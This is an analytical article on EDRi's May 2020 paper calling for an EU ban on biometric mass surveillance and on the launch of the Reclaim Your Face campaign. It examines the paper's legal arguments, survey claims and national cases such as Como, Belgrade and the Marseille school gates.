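# Reclaim Your Face: how EDRi's 2020 call to ban biometric mass surveillance became a campaign

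## Facial recognition in European public spaces before the campaign

Reclaim Your Face is a European campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance, roughly the indiscriminate processing of data about people's faces and bodies in public places. Twelve civil-society organisations launched it on 12 November 2020. Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020) had already put this demand to the European Commission and EU member states on 13 May 2020, in *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, written on behalf of the network European Digital Rights (EDRi). They wrote for readers who already knew how facial recognition works, how EU law applied to it, and what the Commission had decided three months earlier.

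### EDRi

Ten organisations from seven EU countries founded EDRi in Berlin on 8 June 2002. The founders included Bits of Freedom from the Netherlands, the Chaos Computer Club from Germany and Privacy International from the United Kingdom. Their press release, EDRi's *European Digital Rights launches* (2002), gave the reason for joining forces: more and more of the rules on the internet, privacy and interception came from the EU, and the pace had quickened since the attacks of 11 September 2001. (An anniversary history by EDRi puts the formal establishment in June 2003. The press release dates from the week of the Berlin meeting, so 2002 is the safer year for the founding.)

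EDRi is an association of organisations that know their own governments, courts and police forces. According to Digital Watch's *European Digital Rights*, its Brussels office follows EU lawmaking, supplies policymakers with analysis and helps the members coordinate. The May 2020 paper came out of this arrangement. Two people at the Brussels office led the writing, 28 organisations took part in a consultation on it, and groups such as La Quadrature du Net in France and Homo Digitalis in Greece helped with research and review.

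The network had 44 members by then. It had started with mostly technical groups and later took in lawyers, campaigners and academics. It had already campaigned across borders, coordinating protests in more than 200 cities in February 2012 against ACTA, a trade agreement on counterfeiting. It had also spent years lobbying over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. In 2020 it accused governments of failing to enforce that law.

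### How a camera recognises a face

Facial recognition software first finds a face in an image and adjusts it to a standard size and position. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers, called a template. Developers train the network on large collections of photographs so that pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. To compare two faces, the software calculates how similar their templates are and counts a score above a set threshold as a match. The result is always a matter of probability, and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) advised authorities to take the margin of error into account before deploying such systems, according to Biometric Update's *EU rights agency urges authorities to seriously consider biometric facial identification risks*.

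Systems use this comparison in two ways. Verification compares one template with another to confirm that people are who they say they are. An automated passport gate does this with the traveller's face and the passport photograph. Identification compares one template with many to find out who somebody is or whether that person appears in a database.

FRA's *Facial recognition technology* (2019) uses the term "live facial recognition" for comparing camera footage with a database. For example, the police might put a camera at the entrance to a railway station and load it with a watchlist of 500 wanted people. The software makes a template of every face that passes and compares it with all 500. If a similarity score exceeds the threshold, an officer receives an alert and decides whether to stop the person. Otherwise, the software can delete the template at once.

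An example with invented numbers shows why identification is harder than verification. If 10,000 people walk through a station in a day and the system compares each of them with a watchlist of 500 faces, it makes 5 million comparisons. If it wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, the police should expect five false alerts a day. Even if two wanted people pass through the station, most of the alerts would still point to the wrong person. A passport gate with the same software makes one comparison per traveller, so with 10,000 travellers a day it would probably go months without a false match. The police can raise the threshold for a match to get fewer false alerts, but then the camera will miss more of the people they are looking for.

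Better software would reduce these errors, but the system would still have to make a template of each of the 9,998 passers-by who are not on the list to rule them out. Most of the legal argument is about these people.

### The law in 2020

Three pieces of EU law bore on the station camera. None of them settled in advance whether the police could use it.

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm unique identification. A face template meets that definition, but an ordinary CCTV recording does not until somebody runs recognition software on it. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person, with some exceptions. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* summarises these exceptions, which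 include medical care, legal claims, research and data that a person has manifestly made public.

Two of the exceptions matter most for cameras in public places. The first is explicit consent, which works for a phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it but works badly for a street. Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that people cannot freely consent to monitoring in places they need for everyday life, and a sign at the station entrance seems unlikely to change that. The second is substantial public interest, which requires a basis in EU or national law. That law must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and provide safeguards. A shop or a town council therefore cannot simply declare its camera to be in the public interest, but a parliament can pass a law that permits such cameras. This is one reason why campaigners who thought the existing rules already forbade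 most of these systems still wanted an explicit ban.

When police forces and other competent authorities process data to prevent, detect or prosecute crimes, the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) applies instead of the GDPR, through the national laws that implement it. Consent is not a legal basis under the LED. Article 10 allows the processing of biometric data for unique identification only where it is "strictly necessary", with appropriate safeguards, and in principle only where EU or national law authorises it. A working party of the EU's data protection authorities took strict necessity to mean that police must have "precise and particularly solid justifications". The directive also tells authorities to distinguish between suspects and other people, but a camera pointed at a crowd has to scan everyone before that distinction can be made.

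The boundary between the two laws is not always clear. Jakubowska and Naranjo give the example of police who use a watchlist at a football match and also capture the rest of the crowd. National intelligence services fall outside the LED.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which protects private life and personal data, ranks above both. Article 52(1) allows a limit on a Charter right only if the law provides for it and it respects the essence of the right. The limit must also be proportionate, and necessary either for an aim of general interest that the EU recognises or to protect other people's rights.

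To meet these conditions, the station camera would need a public law that tells travellers when the police may scan them. It must also be the case that officers with photographs of the 500 wanted people could not do the job nearly as well, and that arresting two people is worth scanning 10,000. Whether those last two conditions are met depends on who is on the list, how dangerous they are, and how often the camera finds them. The condition about essence is different because no gain in security can make up for breaching it. EDRi would argue that indiscriminate scanning violates the essence of privacy.

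### How widespread was it?

Nobody had a good inventory of facial recognition in European public spaces. According to Jakubowska and Naranjo, at least 15 European countries had by May 2020 experimented with biometric technologies in public spaces in ways that led to mass surveillance: the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Slovenia, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

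Only twelve of these were EU members. Serbia and Switzerland had never joined, and the United Kingdom had left on 31 January 2020, although EU law still applied there until the end of the year. ID Tech Wire's *Digital Rights Group Asks EU Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* wrongly reported the figure as "at least 15 EU member states".

The list is in a footnote that gives no system, date or operator for any country, so readers cannot check each entry. It also includes any biometric technology and any operator, whether a police force, a school or a company. Six months earlier, FRA had looked at something narrower and found few examples of national police forces in the EU using live facial recognition, though several were testing it. The two findings are compatible because in early 2020 Europe had many trials and local projects but little routine police use. London was becoming an exception,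 as the Metropolitan Police had approved live use in January. The count of 15 is good evidence of how far the experiments had spread, but weak evidence of how many people they affected.

### Did 80 per cent of Europeans object?

Jakubowska and Naranjo also write that "over 80% of Europeans are against sharing their facial image with authorities", citing a tweet by FRA. The underlying figure is real, but the survey had no question about whether people were against sharing their image.

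FRA surveyed more than 35,000 people in 2019 and released the first results on 3 March 2020, at a panel on facial recognition in policing. *EU Citizens Reluctant to Share their Biometric Data with Public Authorities* (2020) reported that 17 per cent of people in the EU were willing to share their facial image with public administration for identification.

The full wording appeared in FRA's *Your rights matter* (2020) on 18 June, a month after EDRi's paper. The survey asked which types of personal information people would "be willing to provide to use a service", once for a private company and once for a public administration. Respondents could tick any number of eight items or say they would provide none. The items included home address, date of birth, political views, fingerprints and "your facial image for identity purposes".

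The 83 per cent are people who did not tick a box. By the same subtraction, 37 per cent of Europeans would be "against" giving public authorities their home address, since 63 per cent ticked that box. The question also concerned a person who hands over an image in return for a service, and did not mention police, cameras or public spaces. National results ranged from 9 per cent willing in Germany, Poland and Romania to 33 per cent in France and 65 per cent in Cyprus, which suggests that people were thinking of different services or had different experiences of identity cards.

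Joanna Goodey, who presented the first results for FRA, cautioned that people tend to agree with facial recognition when asked about its use against terrorism, but tend to disagree when asked about their own biometric data. The survey found that Europeans were much more reluctant to give authorities a facial image than their address or date of birth. They were even more reluctant with companies, with which only 6 per cent would share a facial image. The survey cannot show what share of Europeans wanted a ban on facial recognition cameras.

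### The White Paper and the ban that dropped out of it

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, was meanwhile preparing a White Paper to set out policy options on artificial intelligence before any bill. Journalists obtained a draft in January 2020. One option in the draft was to ban public and private actors from using facial recognition in public spaces for a fixed period, such as three to five years. The ban would have given time to develop "a sound methodology for assessing the impacts of this technology" and ways to manage the risks, according to Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*.

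Headlines about a planned ban gave it more weight than the draft did. Drozdiak (2020), in *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*, reported on 17 January that the ban was not among the three options that officials recommended. In the draft, officials called such a ban "a far-reaching measure that might hamper the development and uptake of this technology" and preferred to rely on existing data protection law.

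The Commission soon dropped the idea. Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition* dates the leaked text to December and reports that the next version, dated 21 January, contained no moratorium. Reuters' *European Union drops idea of facial recognition ban in public areas* (2020) reported the change on 30 January. The fullest account of the reasons is *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*, a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times. One unnamed source told the Financial Times that the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed the proposal. Another said that the security community opposed a ban because it considered the technology a good tool. Both accounts are anonymous, but the first fits the leaked draft. The Commission had considered a temporary ban there but had never adopted one as policy.

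The Commission published the final White Paper on 19 February 2020. It proposed reserving new obligations for "high-risk" uses of AI, which normally meant that both the sector and the particular use carried significant risks. Remote biometric identification was an exception and would always count as high-risk, whatever the sector. The White Paper defined it as continuously checking many people in a public space, from a distance, against stored biometric data to establish who they are, which covers facial recognition cameras in a station but not passport gates.

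High-risk systems would be allowed, but their developers and users would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, and the systems would have to pass an assessment before use. The Commission took no position on whether anyone should scan public spaces at all. It read existing law as allowing remote identification only where the use was justified, proportionate and subject to safeguards, and it announced a broad European debate on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify it.

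A public consultation opened the same day. According to IAPP's *European Commission won't rule out potential ban on facial recognition technology*, 28 per cent of respondents supported a ban, though they were not a sample of the population. Kilian Gross, a Commission official, said afterwards that the Commission would not rule out any option. The first deadline for replies was 19 May, according to SCL's *European Commission outlines strategies for data and artificial intelligence* (2020). EDRi published its call for a permanent ban six days earlier.

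## The May 2020 paper and its case for a ban

Ella Jakubowska was the lead author of *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, and Diego Naranjo, EDRi's head of policy, was her co-lead. They had started work before the COVID-19 pandemic, which they thought made their case more urgent. Poland, for example, already required people in quarantine to use an app that sent the police if they failed to share a selfie within 20 minutes of an alert. Jakubowska and Naranjo feared that such surveillance would outlast the emergency.

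EDRi spoke for all 44 of its members, although only 28 organisations had taken part in the consultation. AI-Regulation's *Biometric Mass Surveillance*, a report on a workshop held that December by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, lists 44 organisations as supporters of the call. The paper has no list of signatories, but it thanks several contributors by name, including Access Now, Privacy International and Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law.

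### The argument in five steps

Applied to a station camera with 500 wanted people on its watchlist, the argument runs as follows:

1. The camera processes the face of everyone who walks past, and the police suspect almost none of them of anything.
2. Travellers cannot freely agree to this, because they need the station and the camera scans everyone who uses it.
3. EU law allows a limit on fundamental rights only where no less intrusive method would do, and scanning everybody is never the least intrusive method.
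4. Blanket surveillance also violates the "essence" of privacy and other rights, which no public aim can justify.
5. Such scanning is therefore already illegal. Since governments and companies do it anyway, the EU should ban it explicitly and indefinitely.

The second step matters mostly for shops, schools and councils, as the police cannot rely on consent in any case.

The third argument is weaker than it looks, because Jakubowska and Naranjo support it with the size of the threat to sensitive data and people's freedoms. A threat of that size is a reason to call a measure disproportionate, but it does not show that a milder method would work. Badges can replace face scans at a school gate, but Jakubowska and Naranjo name no substitute for a camera that looks for 500 people among 10,000 travellers. Officers with photographs would intrude less, but they would probably also find fewer of the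 500. A government could argue that nothing else works as well for finding a short list of dangerous people, and whether it was right would depend on the facts of each deployment.

The claim about essence does not depend on such facts, and it is the main basis for the paper's demand for a ban "regardless of any arguments for any specific deployment".

### From stored data to cameras in the street

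Most of the case law in the paper concerns databases and communications. In *S. and Marper v the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that British police had interfered disproportionately with private life through the "blanket and indiscriminate" retention of fingerprints and DNA from people who had not been convicted. The travellers in the station have an even stronger claim to be left alone, since the police never suspected them. However, the court objected to the police keeping the data, and a station camera can delete a template within seconds.

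*Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) is closer in scale. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications. The judges objected that it covered "all persons", with no exceptions or distinctions based on the aim of fighting serious crime. They also thought it likely to make people feel that their private lives were under constant surveillance. Jakubowska and Naranjo reason that this must apply even more to watching how people behave in public.

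But the same judges held that the directive left the essence of privacy intact, because companies kept only metadata, such as who called whom and when, not the content of the calls. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote. It relies on *Schrems I* (2015) to argue that essence is violated. In that case, the Court of Justice held that a law compromises the essence of private life if it gives authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications.

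Scanning faces in a street to log who passed which camera at what time seems more like keeping everybody's phone records than reading everybody's messages. By that analogy, it could be disproportionate, and so unlawful, without affecting the essence of privacy. But cameras can also capture what people do and whom they meet, for instance at a demonstration. People cannot change their faces as they can change a phone number, and EU law gives biometric data special protection. The paper states that indiscriminate collection of such data "undoubtedly" affects the essence of these rights, but it does not explain why the *Digital Rights Ireland* exception would not apply.

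The paper's argument is stronger when it describes the violation as "constant, real-time surveillance" with biometric data. A network of cameras that logs everyone's movements across a city would fit that description. A police van outside a stadium for one afternoon, with software that immediately deletes every non-match, fits it much less well. If a court finds a system disproportionate, the government can propose it again with a shorter watchlist or for a more serious crime, but no such change would make the system lawful if it violates the essence of a right.

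The paper also cites *Big Brother Watch v the United Kingdom* (2018) as an example of the prohibition on mass surveillance. In that case the European Court of Human Rights found fault with the British safeguards but accepted that states could in principle intercept communications in bulk.

A British case, *Bridges v South Wales Police*, directly addressed facial recognition in public places. In September 2019 the High Court accepted that the cameras interfered with the privacy of everyone they scanned, but found the legal safeguards sufficient. The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020, three months after EDRi's paper. According to AI-Regulation, it found breaches of the right to private life, of the rules on assessing data protection risks in advance, and of the police's duty to consider discrimination. The force had never checked whether its software was unacceptably biased by race or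 sex. The first ruling supports EDRi's point that scanning affects everyone who walks past. The appeal ruling left the police a way to continue, because clearer rules and better checks could fix the failings the judges identified.

### Fear, bias and perfect accuracy

Jakubowska and Naranjo add several reasons why the harm goes beyond the scan itself. Their argument about chilling effects comes from a 1983 judgment of Germany's Constitutional Court on the national census. The court reasoned that people who assume the state records who attends a meeting may decide to stay away, and it considered this a loss to democracy as well as to the individual. On this view, a camera can do harm even if nobody misuses the footage, as long as people believe somebody might. The paper gives no figures for how many people have avoided a place because of facial recognition.

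*Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* argues that the police already watch some groups more than others, including migrants, poor communities and people of colour, and that mass surveillance will affect these groups most. It adds that facial recognition software makes far more errors in identifying women of colour. For this it cites *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their results are a reason for concern about face analysis in general, but they did not measure how often a watchlist produces false alerts.

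*Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* argues that better software would not solve the problem. It objects to inaccurate biometric mass surveillance but warns that "if it is 100% accurate, it can be even worse". Jakubowska repeated the point at the December workshop. A perfect system would never send an officer after the wrong person, which would clearly benefit innocent travellers, but it could also identify everyone at a protest. Which effect matters more depends on who controls the watchlist and what they use it for.

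Function creep, the gradual use of a system for new purposes, is also important to the argument. *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* gives the example of bulk communications data, which European states first collected to find terrorists and later used for crimes such as burglary. Once cameras are in place, adding another category of people to a watchlist takes very little work. Legal safeguards give limited protection against this, because a later parliament can change them.

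The argument from dignity is more ambitious because Article 1 of the Charter makes human dignity inviolable. If scanning faces in public violates dignity, no emergency can excuse it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, had criticised the technology for turning people's faces into objects. But FRA, which the paper also cites, wrote only that the effect on people's lives "may be" serious enough to affect their capacity to live with dignity. The paper describes the violation as using people's characteristics against them in ways that are "not justified or proportionate", so its argument still depends on the proportionality test it was supposed to avoid.

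### The school gates in Marseille and Nice

The paper's main worked example is a plan for facial recognition gates at Ampère high school in Marseille. A second school, Les Eucalyptus in Nice, was to have them too. The president of the Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region first consulted the CNIL, France's data protection authority, in October 2017, according to Hogan Lovells' *Facial recognition challenged by French administrative court*. On 14 December 2018 the regional council voted to launch the trial without the CNIL's authorisation. The French human rights league LDH (2020) reported that the American company Cisco was to pay for all of it, and the region hoped to extend the system to all its high schools.

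According to a text from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the cameras would compare each pupil's face with the photograph in the pupil's school record book. They would then identify which people inside the school had permission to be there. The region wanted to help staff at the entrance, shorten the checks and keep out intruders.

Jakubowska and Naranjo accept that aim as legitimate, but argue that identity badges would achieve it less intrusively and that collecting children's biometric data is disproportionate to letting them into school. They also doubt that pupils could refuse freely. At a Polish school that used fingerprints to hand out lunches, children who opted out had to wait until their 600 schoolmates had gone through the queue.

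In October 2019, the CNIL also considered facial recognition at a high school disproportionate because less intrusive means, such as badges, existed. It said that the region could not legally introduce the technology, according to AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée* (2019). Georges Leonetti defended the project in INA's *La CNIL refuse l’installation de caméras à comparaison faciale dans des lycées*, arguing that the gates threatened nobody's freedoms and dealt with a risk to pupils. The region was expected to submit a new application.

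La Quadrature du Net, LDH, a parents' federation and a teaching union had meanwhile sued. On 27 February 2020 the Tribunal administratif de Marseille, in *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2020), annulled the decision to launch the trial. It held that the region had no power to make that decision, because head teachers are responsible for supervising pupils and keeping schools safe. It found that a signature on a form was not enough to show free consent, because pupils are under the authority of the people who run the school. It also found that the region had not shown that its aims were a matter of public interest, or that badges, combined with video surveillance if necessary, would fail to achieve them.

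The judgment strongly supports what EDRi says about consent and necessity in schools, but it is less useful for public spaces. Badges work at a school because the staff know in advance who may enter, and the police have no comparable list for a public square. The judges did not address the essence of a right or examine the claimants' argument about the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and they did not object to ordinary video surveillance as an alternative.

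Jakubowska and Naranjo also write as if the trial had taken place, accusing the region of "gathering data when it was unjustified". But both schools were still waiting for the CNIL's approval when it refused, and the Tribunal administratif de Marseille treated the trial as never carried out.

### What EDRi asked for

The paper ends with six demands, three to the member states and three to the European Commission. Most of them also involve other EU bodies.

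| | Addressee | Demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Member states | Stop at once any use of biometrics in public spaces that might lead to mass surveillance, and allow no new ones. The European Council should hold a political debate in support. |
| 2 | Member states, with national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Board, their joint body | Publish all existing and planned deployments of this kind. |
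| 3 | Member states | Drop planned laws that would establish such processing. Allow only targeted, proportionate identity checks, with effective remedies against abuse. |
| 4 | The Commission, especially its home affairs and research departments | Stop funding projects that could contribute to biometric mass surveillance. EU agencies such as Europol and Frontex should make sure that their support does not help states to abuse rights. |
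| 5 | The Commission, with advice from the European Data Protection Supervisor | Review existing EU laws on biometrics that contribute to mass surveillance, then revise or repeal them or issue guidance. |
| 6 | The Commission, including the departments that led work on the White Paper | Bring in an immediate and indefinite ban, through legislation and other means, and if necessary take member states to court. |

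The second demand would have filled a gap in EDRi's own evidence, since nobody had a reliable inventory of these systems. The sixth covers both court action and new legislation. The Commission can take a member state to court only for breaking existing EU law, which fits the claim that the scanning is already illegal. New legislation would be a fallback if judges disagreed. EDRi later sought legislation through a citizens' initiative.

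### What would remain legal

Unlocking one's own phone falls outside the ban because it does not affect anyone else's use of public space. Jakubowska and Naranjo also exclude from the ban targeted surveillance, consensual authentication of individuals, and public health or commercial uses, provided they have no potential for mass surveillance. They stress that many of these uses may still be unlawful for other reasons.

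The paper sets four conditions for targeted use by the police, all of which must be met. The use must be strictly necessary and proportionate. A public and precise law must authorise it and set how long the police may keep data and when they must destroy data about people who were not the target. There must be safeguards against abuse, including published criteria for watchlists, reasonable suspicion that a particular person is involved in a serious crime or threat, a prior assessment of the data protection risks, and independent authorisation. Finally, the police must keep the data secure.

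It is hard to tell whether a live watchlist camera could ever meet the paper's conditions. The reference to watchlists suggests that it might. Elsewhere the paper says that random passers-by are "an inherent feature of public spaces" and obscure the possibility of targeted use, which suggests that it could not. One of the safeguards would also require the police to inform people whose biometric data they captured, even if they took no further action against them. To notify a passer-by, the police would first have to identify that person. The conditions make more sense for a detective who compares one suspect's photograph with a police database.

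### Would a risk assessment be enough?

In its White Paper, the Commission offered an alternative to a ban. It acknowledged that facial recognition in public "carries specific risks for fundamental rights", according to Biometric Update's *New EU AI strategy puts remote biometric identification in high risk category*, and wanted to manage those risks with mandatory requirements and checks before use.

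When the White Paper came out, Naranjo warned against deploying these technologies "without fully understanding their impacts on people and their rights", according to Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition*. That concern would have justified a temporary halt while researchers studied the effects. By May, he and Jakubowska were arguing that no study could make mass surveillance acceptable. They wrote that the Commission should not "risk-assess" it, just as it would not risk-assess genocide or torture.

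The comparison with torture assumes what EDRi needs to prove. The prohibition of torture has no exceptions, whereas the Charter allows proportionate limits on privacy as long as they respect its essence. The paper makes a better argument elsewhere, which is that requirements on training data, accuracy and human oversight test whether a system works properly, while EDRi objects even to systems that work perfectly. A broader assessment could cover whether the police should use the system at all. The CNIL did consider whether the school gates should be used, and its refusal stopped them before they scanned any pupils. This supports assessing systems in advance, at least where an authority asks for permission and respects the answer.

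### Was existing law enough?

According to EDRi's *10,000 people demand a ban on biometric mass surveillance*, published in November 2020, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital affairs, had recently announced that the EU needed no additional regulation of biometrics, though EDRi did not quote her. The Next Web's *Automated facial recognition breaches GDPR, says EU digital chief* (2020) quoted her telling reporters in February that the "GDPR would say 'don't use it', because you cannot get consent". Reich's *EU Commission Embraces Remote Facial Recognition?* reported that she had also said the Commission would not propose any EU-level measure at that point. Kilian Gross, who would not rule out a ban, nevertheless told a parliamentary committee in September that Europe already had "strong legislation on facial recognition", according to Biometric Update's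 *European Commission hasn't completely ruled out biometric facial recognition ban in public*.

Vestager and EDRi agreed about consent, but EDRi argued that the law did not work in practice. It described a game of "whack-a-mole" in which campaigners and regulators chased one system after another. A coalition of 52 organisations, including EDRi, gave an Italian example in *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021), a letter to the EU's justice commissioner, Didier Reynders. Campaigners had successfully challenged a system in Como, but the same use then appeared in Turin.

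Jakubowska blamed governments for giving data protection authorities too little money, staff and political support. According to AI-Regulation, she said at the December workshop that the Belgian authority had learned from a press article that Brussels Airport was using mass facial recognition. Her example is a good argument for better-funded regulators but a weaker one for a ban, since an authority cannot enforce a ban against a camera it does not know about. A ban would help once the authority had found the camera, because its staff would no longer have to argue over necessity and proportionality in every case.

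The exceptions in the law give EDRi a stronger argument. Vestager's remark about consent does not cover police acting under the LED, or a parliament invoking substantial public interest under the GDPR. The 52 organisations pointed to Denmark, where national legislation had led to biometric surveillance of people at football matches, which they considered contrary to the Charter. But unless a court agreed, the cameras had a legal basis that a larger budget for the Danish regulator would not have removed. An EU ban would have taken precedence over the national law.

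## The local disputes, the twelve organisations and the launch

While EDRi's Brussels office argued for an EU-wide ban, several EDRi members were challenging individual systems in their own countries. Reclaim Your Face drew on those disputes when it started in November 2020. In its launch press release, the campaign credited civil-society groups with five successes "in past months": stopping facial recognition in French schools, stopping an unlawful system in the Italian city of Como, calling for an investigation of the Greek police, celebrating Prague's refusal to introduce the technology, and mapping Belgrade's cameras. The French claim refers to the school gates in Marseille and Nice, which the CNIL and a court blocked before any pupils used them.

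### Como

Como bought six cameras for a park next to its railway station. The software could capture the faces of passers-by and search for anyone on a "blacklist", while a "red list" kept VIPs out of the recordings. The system could also raise an alert when somebody loitered, left a package or crossed a virtual line. These details come from Privacy International's *How facial recognition is spreading in Italy*, by Laura Carrer, Riccardo Coluccini and Philip Di Salvo, who investigated it for the Italian edition of Wired. Carrer was a fellow of the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights group, and Coluccini was its vice-president.

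The three used freedom of information requests to reconstruct the purchase. Huawei had approached the municipality in September 2018 to show its smart-city products. The municipality then held a public tender, which A2A Smart City, the only bidder, won with Huawei's technology. Officials assessed the data protection risks only after awarding the contract, and their assessment left out the most intrusive functions. In one document, the municipal police justified the cameras partly by events in 2016, when hundreds of migrants were stranded in the park after border guards turned them back from Switzerland. But the local chief of police told the journalists that the province was among the safest in Italy and that the station area had no particular crime problem.

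The campaign's claim about Como is accurate. On 26 February 2020 the Italian data protection authority found the processing illegal and ordered the municipality to suspend it. The investigators say their requests for documents prompted the authority's inquiry, months before Wired published the story in June. According to *Facial Recognition*, a summary by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, the processing was illegal because no national law authorised such a system and set conditions for its use. That ground is narrower than EDRi's, since the Italian parliament could remove the obstacle by passing a law.

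In May 2020 the municipality installed more facial recognition cameras in other parts of the city in case their use became legal, but left them switched off. Local newspapers reported in August that the system had failed the municipality's own tests. The Italian authority later blocked a live system that the national police had acquired, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022). In 2022 the authority stopped facial recognition until a specific law was in place, or at least until the end of 2023, though Techzine's *Italy bans facial recognition* notes an exception for law enforcement.

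### Belgrade

In January 2019 Serbia's interior minister announced on television that Belgrade would get Huawei cameras with facial recognition. The plan was for 1,000 cameras at 800 locations. SHARE Foundation, a Belgrade digital rights group, asked the ministry where the cameras would go and how it had bought them. The ministry refused to answer, partly on the ground that the procurement documents were confidential. Huawei had meanwhile published a case study of the project on its website, but removed it soon after SHARE publicised the contents.

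SHARE then asked residents to find the cameras themselves. Residents posted photographs of them with the location and the hashtag #hiljadekamera ("thousands of cameras"). Global Voices' *Documentary exposes the threat of facial recognition surveillance in Serbia* (2020) dates the project's website to May 2020. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Biometrics in Belgrade*, which SHARE staff wrote, reports that by 20 March 2021 the project's map showed more than 1,055 cameras at 473 locations, whereas the ministry's website listed 243 locations.

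The map was an achievement, but the press release oversold it as a "comprehensive mapping of all live facial recognition cameras". Volunteers were still adding cameras months later, and a photograph of a camera cannot show what software processes its footage. SHARE's own staff wrote in 2021 that the police appeared to be using the cameras mainly for ordinary video surveillance. In May of that year, a police official told the Serbian parliament that facial recognition was not in use. Nobody outside the ministry could verify this, but it was consistent with what SHARE had found.

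One reason the official gave was that Serbia's data protection commissioner saw no legal basis for the processing. The commissioner had rejected the ministry's first risk assessment, and SHARE Foundation's *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade* reports that his opinion confirmed the criticisms SHARE and two other groups had published. The ministry tried again in April 2020 with an assessment of a system that would have 8,100 cameras, including ones on uniforms and vehicles, and software to detect the face of everyone who walked past the surveillance cameras. The commissioner rejected this assessment too.

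The government next tried to change the law. In September 2021 a member of the European Parliament warned that a draft bill might give the cameras a legal basis (ANSA, *Serbia:NGO, concerns for law leading to 'total surveillance'*, 2021). The government withdrew the bill that month and a second one later (Perkov, Adamović and colleagues, *Beyond the Face*, 2023).

### The Greek police

In 2019, the Hellenic Police signed a €4 million contract for 1,000 portable devices. Officers could use them to scan the face or fingerprints of anyone they stopped in the street and immediately compare the scans with national, EU and international databases. The EU's Internal Security Fund paid three quarters of the cost, according to EDRi's *Greece’s AI Smart Policing system ruled unlawful after €4 million public spending*. EDRi asked the Commission in May 2020 to stop this kind of funding.

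Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, exposed the project in December 2019 together with the research organisation AlgorithmWatch. In March 2020 it asked the Greek data protection authority for an opinion on the contract. In June it also filed two complaints about a central police database with the fingerprints of every Greek passport holder. The authority began investigating both matters in August, according to the longer launch statement, EDRi's *Campaign “Reclaim Your Face” calls for a Ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020).

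By the launch, Homo Digitalis had an open investigation but no ruling. The press release claimed no more than that, although it referred to the police's "use of facial recognition" when the finished devices would not arrive until September 2021. The authority did not decide until 31 December 2025, when it warned the police not to activate the system. Digital Watch's *Smart policing project halted by Greek data protection authority* explains that the rules the police relied on covered only suspects and detainees and not modern biometric technology. Homo Digitalis called the decision a vindication, but by then the Greek state had paid the full €4 million.

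### Prague

In 2019 the Prague police asked the city to let them test facial recognition at six busy places, including a train station and metro entrances in the Old Town. Jan Vobořil, a lawyer at the Czech privacy group Iuridicum Remedium (IuRe), objected that crime was falling and said the cameras should not become "a toy for the police to watch us", according to Radio Prague International's *Prague police seek okay to test facial recognition camera system*. The city consulted the data protection office, which complained that it had received only a general request with no assessment of the risks.

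Mayor Zdeněk Hřib rejected the plan as a "Chinese-style Big Brother project", and councillors indicated that they would not allow it. The police and the interior minister replied that they had only been gauging reactions to the idea, Radio Prague International's *Daily news summary* reported. The city did reject the plan, but about a year before the launch, and IuRe was one of several critics. EDRi's launch statement claimed less than the press release, mentioning only that IuRe was mapping Czech biometric systems and preparing a legal study and a seminar in parliament.

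The city's decision also left Prague's largest system, at the airport, untouched. Its 145 cameras compared passengers with a database of wanted people, and the police said the cameras had helped to catch more than 160 of them, according to CNN Prima News. IuRe took up the case in 2021. The data protection office spent almost four years on its inspection, and the police switched the system off in August 2025, after new EU rules had begun to require a judge's approval for each use, according to EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras*. But Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) reported that the High Court in Prague allowed the system to return at the end of 2025 under a permit of up to 12 months.

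### The Netherlands

Bits of Freedom chose technical demonstrations over a dispute with an authority. It connected Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, to a public livestream to show how easily somebody could build a tool for stalking. Unlike the other cases, this project made the point that anyone with access to a webcam above a busy square could attempt this kind of surveillance without a police contract. Bits of Freedom also helped students at the Digital Society School with a program that generates faces to print on masks. The masks were meant to fool software trained to recognise people with their mouths covered, but EDRi gave no test results.

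### Who founded the coalition?

Twelve organisations from the EDRi network founded Reclaim Your Face. Seven of them, including EDRi, had helped write the May paper, judging by the contributors whom Jakubowska and Naranjo thanked by name.

| Organisation | Base | Named in the May paper | Case cited at the launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDRi | Brussels | Yes | |
| Access Now | International | Yes | |
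| ARTICLE 19 | United Kingdom | Yes | |
| Bits of Freedom | Netherlands | Yes | Demonstrations |
| Homo Digitalis | Greece | Yes | Hellenic Police |
| La Quadrature du Net | France | Yes | School gates |
| Privacy International | United Kingdom | Yes | |
| Chaos Computer Club | Germany | No | |
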